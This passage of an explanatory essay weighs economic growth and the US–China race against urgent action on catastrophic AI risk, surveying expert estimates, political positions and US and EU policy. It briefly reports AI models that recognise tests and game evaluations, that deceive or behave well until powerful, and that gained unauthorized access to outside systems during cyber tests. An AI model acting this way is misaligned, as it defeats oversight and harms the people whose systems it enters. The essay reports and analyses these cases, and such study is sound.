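# Should AI Safety Be Traded for Economic Advantage or Treated as Urgent?

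## What is being weighed against what

Governments and AI companies disagree about whether to delay or weaken measures against catastrophic AI risk for the sake of economic growth, national power or a diplomatic deal. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because systems act against their developers' intentions. Most of the argument concerns the governments of the United States and China, which compete over the technology, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

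### Three questions

Public debate tends to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether a country should accept a greater risk of AI catastrophe in return for more growth depends on the size of the gains, the size of the risk, and discounting, which means giving future gains and losses less weight than present ones.

A country can reasonably put off safety measures until it understands the risk better, or until harm has begun to show, if waiting brings useful knowledge and the catastrophe is unlikely to happen first.

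Negotiators call it linkage when a state makes a concession in one field depend on a concession in another. Whether states should link AI safety to other fields, such as tariffs or chip sales, depends mostly on what the other side would do in return and whether anyone could check that it had done so.

A person can accept some risk from AI for the sake of its benefits and still oppose delaying action on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). His company builds frontier models anyway, so he accepts some risk for the benefits, but he wants the industry to slow down now. Someone else might think that no plausible rise in income justifies a 5% chance of mass death and still favor waiting, because nobody yet knows which rules would lower that chance.

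### The goods on each side

Income is the easiest benefit to quantify. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, found that the median respondent in every group expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private baselines are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Growing at 2.5% rather than 1.7% for 25 years would leave the economy about a fifth larger.

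Faster AI progress could bring much more wealth and better health. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong measured record of prediction. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% over the past two decades. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria are forecast to kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million under slow progress, and US life expectancy in 2100 is forecast to reach 95 years instead of 85. Forecasters expect almost no change in how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

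The remaining benefits on this side are military strength and the lead, which is how many months US frontier models are ahead of their closest Chinese rivals. Officials who value the lead see it as a source of commercial and military power. Its value is hard to express in dollars or lives, so it is hard to weigh against anything else.

The other side of the trade-off is a lower chance of three kinds of harm. Misuse includes cases such as a group using AI to design a pathogen. Accidents happen without anyone intending harm, such as when an AI system makes an error while running a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and people can no longer correct or stop them.

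LEAP's panel forecast these harms a few weeks before it forecast the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a global catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, the median chance by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In these forecasts, the rapid progress that adds ten years to American lives also adds about eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But the forecasts compare slow progress with rapid progress, and a given safety rule might slow a country's progress by only a small part of that difference.

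### What "safety measures" covers

How much growth a country gives up depends on which measure it adopts. From cheapest to dearest, the main options are:

- Disclosure. Developers publish, or report to a government, their test results, safety plans and serious incidents. It costs staff time and perhaps some trade secrets.
- Outside testing. Independent evaluators examine a model, ideally before its release. The developer has to give them access and may lose some weeks.
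- Power to block a release. A government can keep a finished model off the market, after the developer has already paid to train it.
- Pacing. Developers slow the improvement of frontier models without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Customers get better models later, and a country that slows alone gives up some of its lead.
- A pause. Developers temporarily stop work on more capable models. Everyone forgoes the gains for as long as it lasts.

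The economically costlier options are now part of ordinary politics. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government came close on June 12, 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count that order because both models were already out. Amodei called for pacing in his September essay, and the economist Noah Smith reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and began drafting a ban on "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability, with prison terms of up to 20 years. *An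 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that only global coordination among all relevant companies and governments could halt the race.

Many arguments against a pause do not apply to milder measures such as disclosure, but people on both sides blur the distinction. Some evidence, all of it opinion, suggests that moderate measures would make AI considerably safer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They judged each risk twice, once under business as usual and once with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. With those efforts, their mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous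 capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. It fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competitive races between developers.

Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from those figures. It sets a low bar for catastrophe, counting one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable social harm. The term "pragmatic" was also deliberately left undefined, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another a licensing agency.

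### The hazard rate

Deferral is a choice about time, so judging it requires a measure of risk per unit of time. One such measure is the hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1% a month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99¹², or about 0.886. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is then about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely.

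Suppose a safety measure would halve the hazard rate to 0.5% a month. The yearly chance would drop to just under 6%, so delaying the measure by a year adds about 5.5 percentage points of risk. If the hazard rate were 0.2% a *year*, the same delay would add a tenth of a point, and a government might reasonably prefer to use the year to learn which measures work. More capable models could also raise the hazard rate over time, and better safety techniques could lower it.

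### What experts estimate

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, brought the experts' risk estimates to a wide public. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him the same day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

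In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He argues that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine whether this happens. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects his view that several basic disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course.

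Surveys of larger groups give lower central figures and a very wide spread. In the best-known one, a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as restated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. That adds little independent evidence, since the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including expert polls. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters tried for months to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss its results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

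| Source | Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
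| Kauk | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The rows measure different things. LEAP's question leaves out a loss of control in which few people die, while the 2023 survey includes it, and the Delphi study would count a sufficiently expensive cyberattack. Some of the estimates are easier to compare as annual risks. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% a year from then to 2100. Hubinger's figure is for a worse outcome and implies at least 1% a year, five times the panel's rate for 2030 to 2050.

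Some prominent researchers think the danger of AI causing human extinction is remote. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees real and growing harms from AI but dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

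Others object to the numbers themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions seemed to presuppose an existential threat. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey that four wordings produced similar medians, three at 5% and one at 10%. This addresses the worry about wording, but not the possibility that people who share Dietterich's view also declined to take part.

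Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the odds of a large asteroid strike from physics and from thousands of small strikes. For extinction by AI there is neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory, so the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good forecasting record does not help much. A forecaster could be perfect except for never going below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million, and under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to expose the flaw. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, concedes part of this. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is giving a "gut feeling".

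The objection is a strong reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't support a figure of zero, and a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much precaution to take. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, and counting the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says 25% might have firm evidence on both sides, or might have almost none and be picking a number between the extremes. Irving's 50% looks closer to the second case. The distinction matters to a policymaker considering deferral because research might reduce ignorance.

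### Three positions

The advantage-first position puts growth, military strength and the lead in AI ahead of new restrictions. Its most powerful supporter is the Trump administration. In September 2026 the president was resisting calls for a slowdown, according to Smith, and the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning that prominent researchers had endorsed (Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Narayanan and Kapoor want to wait for evidence. They accept that unknown dangers may exist but think a democratic state should not base burdensome limits, such as limits on the open release of models, on forecasts that nobody can justify to the people who would bear the burden. Those who want to act now include Hubinger, Irving and Amodei, but they disagree about how far to go. Irving wants development to pause, while Amodei wants it to slow down.

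## The case for putting growth and national advantage first

Supporters of this position argue that restrictions do more harm than good while the technology is young and China is close behind, though few of them call safety worthless.

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this case at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He told the assembled leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he added that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a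 case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people build and sell a new technology without first getting approval.

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

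David Sacks, a technology investor, has made the case in the most detail. He was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

### Delay costs lives and income

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that the new industrial revolution would never come if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. When a useful technology arrives a year late, people lose a year of its benefits, and some die of things it would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has formalized this argument.

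In the LEAP forecasts, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If this gap grows evenly from now on, by about 48,000 deaths a year, a safety rule that delays every benefit by two months would lead to roughly 8,000 more deaths a year, or about 190,000 by 2050. That is a heavy toll for a testing period, and it includes only three diseases.

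The same calculation can support the rule. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the two-month delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Counting AI's other benefits would raise that threshold, perhaps by a lot. On the other hand, most safety rules delay only the newest model, while doctors and researchers keep using the models already on sale.

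### Power goes to whoever leads

People who make the national power argument see falling behind in AI as a danger in itself. They say AI strengthens armies, intelligence services and industries, so the leading country can sell its systems abroad and shape how others use them. If that country is authoritarian, its surveillance and censorship spread to the rest of the world. Vance said in Paris that partnering with such governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a "sprint to superintelligence" ahead of China.

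Some people who want to slow AI development accept much of this argument. Amodei wants the United States to slow down only as much as it can without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

Sacks's best evidence came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of software that users see. "This is how you lose the AI race", Sacks wrote. He blamed the push for federal approval of models before release and bans on new data centers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that US regulators cannot directly control such a release. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own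 machines.

Kimi K3 shows that China was close, but it is weak evidence that American rules were the reason. Gary Marcus made this objection at the time in *An open letter to David Sacks*. By then the White House had been removing restrictions for a year and a half, and the approval process that Sacks feared was mostly a proposal. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a prediction that new rules would narrow the gap further.

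"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that someone can win. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. In 2025 the most popular model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month. Sacks himself observed in August 2025 that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, and he called this good news because it kept any single system from dominating. If he was right, coming second by a few months means losing sales and some military advantage, but it is hardly a final defeat. A small lead would be decisive if AI could improve itself so fast that no one could ever catch the leader, but the danger of losing control of AI would then also be greatest.

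A more modest version of the argument avoids this problem. Vance wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" and other countries' "partner of choice". A country with a steady lead can benefit through export markets and technical standards even if nobody wins outright.

### Regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules

AI changes faster than legislatures can act, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A rule written today may miss the real danger and burden harmless products for years.

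In October 2026, for example, Sacks objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would classify a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Sacks argued that a fixed threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $64 million today will cost $8 million in six years, and a startup could afford it. But lawmakers could raise the threshold over time, and Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

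Having more rule-makers makes the problem worse. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Vance also warned of regulatory capture, saying that large established companies often ask for the rules that suit them.

Sacks would replace an approval process with product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Regulators would not have to predict harms, because courts would judge what had happened and companies, which know their systems best, would decide how to prevent it. Sacks objects less to a slowdown than to government involvement in it. When Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown in September, he told them to go ahead, since they were the frontier, but to stop asking for an approval regime and a suspension of antitrust law (Constantin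 (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Liability works well for frequent, moderate harms. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for millions of deaths and there might be no working courts to order payment. A company's incentive to take care stops growing once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns. Regulators' ignorance is also a poor argument against disclosure rules and outside testing, which would give them some of the knowledge they lack.

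### Wealth and technical strength pay for later protection

Richer countries can spend more on hospitals, sturdy power grids and research. A country that leads in AI can also use its best models for defense, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Trump told reporters in Ireland that winning would help address the risks. On this view, taking safety measures too early uses up the resources that would make later measures effective.

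Strong American AI protects against some misuse, especially by foreign governments and criminals. It protects less against systems that act contrary to their developers' intentions, since an American model can do that as readily as a Chinese one. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times made this argument the day after Trump spoke (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Beijing's own interest in making the argument doesn't affect whether it is correct.

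The argument also depends on the leader at some point starting to trade its advantage for safety. Amodei would trade some of the lead now. Trump wants to keep the lead, and a country that is always racing to keep its lead never reaches the point where it can be careful.

### What Washington did with the argument

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). Three days later he ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The administration released an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and launched the Genesis Mission in November, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).

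The administration then turned to the states. Congress had tried and failed to limit state AI laws, the Workplace Privacy Report notes, so on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against them. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, and this one works through lawsuits and money. According to the official text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it has four main parts:

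- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to part of a federal fund for broadband.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
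- White House advisers were to draft a federal law with the same overriding effect, known as preemption.

The order required the draft law to spare state rules on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. Catastrophic risk is not among the named exceptions, although the order leaves room for "other topics". California's 2025 law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety plans could therefore be a target for preemption. The White House's proposed 2026 legislative framework would preempt state laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

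A single national standard is a reasonable aim, and a company facing 50 sets of rules has a real complaint. But the order began attacking state laws before any federal standard existed to replace them. In effect, this postpones action on catastrophic risk with no end date.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, also in the name of competitiveness. The European Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The proposal put them off until December 2, 2027, at the latest, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

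The postponement has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the proposal did not change that date. Europe is also adopting the tool that Sacks prefers. From December 9, 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not have to prove negligence, as Constantin points out.

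### Safety measures the administration accepted

In 2026 the Trump administration took several steps that seem to contradict its own arguments. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary system that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies look for software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. Less than a year and a half earlier, Trump had abolished a requirement to share test results with the government.

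On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls (laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

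Leading AI companies agreed to the details of the voluntary system at a White House meeting in August, but the government kept the text from the public (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy should trouble people who put growth first as much as it troubles safety advocates, because startups can plan around even strict rules, but only if they can read them.

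The broadest step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

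The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the phrase "morally binding" to describe it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

It does at least have deadlines. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

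Most of these measures are compatible with putting national advantage first. Export controls and checks for software flaws treat AI as a matter of national security, which the administration has always ranked above free enterprise. The accord places little burden on the companies and slows nobody down. The June withdrawal is harder to reconcile with this position, because it kept two leading American models off the market for 19 days during a race that the president says decides everything.

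### A small risk, or a risk worth taking?

The case for speed can rest on either the claim that catastrophic AI risk is small or the claim that it may be large but the gains justify it. Trump made both within minutes in Ireland, when he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that the United States had to stay ahead. Sacks leans toward the first. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Vance leans toward the second. He closed his Paris speech by comparing AI to a saber, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones, and granted that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

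Sacks offered evidence about the systems themselves that bears on the claim that the risk is small, in the August 2025 post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that "doomers" had predicted that one model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the top models had stayed close together and specialized, and they still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He acknowledged that this could change.

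His evidence counts against one route to catastrophe, the sudden escape of a single system, but it has little bearing on misuse, which becomes easier when many developers offer similar capabilities. A year later, the industry was reporting problems that his indicators would not have caught. Chen recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own scale. Neither event shows that extinction is likely, but they do show that dangerous abilities can arrive while the leading models still have similar capabilities.

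The claim that the risk is worth taking requires other evidence: estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the gains, and how much restraint would reduce each. Vance's speech, Trump's answer and Sacks's post give no probability of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the three men would accept a 1% chance of it, or 10%, for the growth they expect.

The best reply from those who put growth first is that the risk hardly depends on what Washington does. If Chinese developers would build the same systems a few months later, American restraint would give up the gains and leave most of the danger in place. The strength of this reply depends on how closely China follows and whether its progress relies on American advances. Sacks weakened the reply when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, because if they are, their slowing down would delay the most dangerous systems.

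## The case for waiting for evidence before imposing strict rules

People who want to wait think a government should find out which harms AI causes and which safeguards work before it restricts what companies may build or release. Their argument does not depend on there being a race with China.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

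The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected against serious harm. In this version of the dilemma, rules as well as technologies become hard to change. A company that has paid to comply with a rule may want its competitors to pay too, and the agency that enforces it has staff and a budget to defend.

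The report makes no policy recommendations, and its senior advisers, who include both Narayanan and Hinton, disagree about policy. But it finds that models have become harder to test reliably before release, because they more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the case for waiting, since if tests reveal less as models improve, a year of waiting yields less knowledge than it used to.

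### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it changes society only as fast as people and organizations can absorb it, like earlier general-purpose technologies. Someone has to build a product around each new capability, and customers have to change how they work. Meanwhile, people notice failures and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

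They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. Suppose a robot is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with something important. Organizations trust a system with serious decisions only after it has proved reliable in less serious ones.

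A system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use better AI to detect deception, and rely on further defenses outside the model. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument, because a good record in low-stakes work is reassuring only if it predicts behavior when the stakes are high, and that prediction is less reliable when models can recognize a test.

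Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to help because they think the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is like the risk of an asteroid strike. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Similarly, the true risk of a catastrophic loss of control may be zero, and research could show whether it is. By contrast, more observation would do little to settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade.

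The analogy gives only limited support for waiting, because the astronomers knew they had seven years and nobody knows the equivalent deadline for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the main camps in the AI debate to keep disagreeing whatever the evidence, so a government that waited for experts to agree might never act.

They therefore look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever camp is right. They reject "nonproliferation", or limiting how many people and companies can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on publishing model weights. Such limits might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on a single line of defense.

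Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. It includes research funding, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. They also support transparency requirements for developers, so their position is compatible with many new laws. They are more cautious in favoring open release of models, and say governments should be ready to reverse that policy if AI develops differently than they expect.

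Some of these measures would help policymakers gather more evidence while they wait. Narayanan and Kapoor note how little anyone knows about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Researchers with other views on the risk also want better data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

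### How their position has developed

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan answered the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI would change the labor market slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, allows for precaution but argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it is meant to prevent harm that nobody has demonstrated, if it burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or if it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking.

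Advocates of waiting use encryption as their main historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Automated tools for finding software flaws, which work far faster than people, have a similar history. They have been freely available for years, and defenders became their main users.

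These cases show that governments can badly misjudge a new technology. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people could repair the damage when the early internet's defenses failed. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that even those transitions were painful and that teenagers brought down major websites.

Their practical objection to nonproliferation is stronger. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. They want governments to use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak points. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time.

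But resilience requires government funding, and a country that rejects strict rules and also neglects resilience is not preparing while it waits. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that Washington's record is poor. In May they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

By September 2026, Narayanan was willing to name full recursive self-improvement as a target for regulation, meaning a closed loop in which AI systems build their own successors without human oversight. In a note on Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own work, Narayanan called this a more important and more workable target than limits based on computing power or harm. Narayanan wants evidence before strict rules, yet this rule would apply before the closed loop had hurt anyone.

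Narayanan and Kapoor now study how close that loop is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization, STABL, that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

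### Why Anthropic asked only for transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic waited before seeking stricter domestic rules, though it has since decided to stop waiting. In 2023 and 2024, the company already thought future models might help people make biological weapons that could threaten millions. But it did not know exactly what form the risks would take, how best to test for them, or how to reduce them, so a detailed law might have missed the real dangers.

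Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which would give legislators information they could use to write narrower, better rules later. It backed such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. It also supported export controls on chips, so its preference for waiting applied mainly to rules on American developers.

By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify strict rules. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. He wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

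This is an interested party's account, written afterward, and disclosure was also the cheapest kind of regulation for Anthropic. But the account also includes Amodei's fear that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology, which is awkward for anyone who favors waiting. People remain exposed to a danger both while evidence of it is gathered and while legislators act on that evidence.

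Governments could shorten the second part by passing conditional rules in advance. For example, a law might require a developer to meet a certain security standard before releasing a model if outside tests show that the model can give substantial help with a biological weapon. That would preserve much of the benefit of waiting, provided the tests work.

In the same essay, Amodei warned against adopting even tougher measures before the evidence supported them. Three months later, he called for the industry to slow down.

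### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. The figures are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a government can adopt a strict rule now or wait a year, after which it will know whether the rule is necessary. If it acts now, the country bears the following costs, which it could avoid by waiting:

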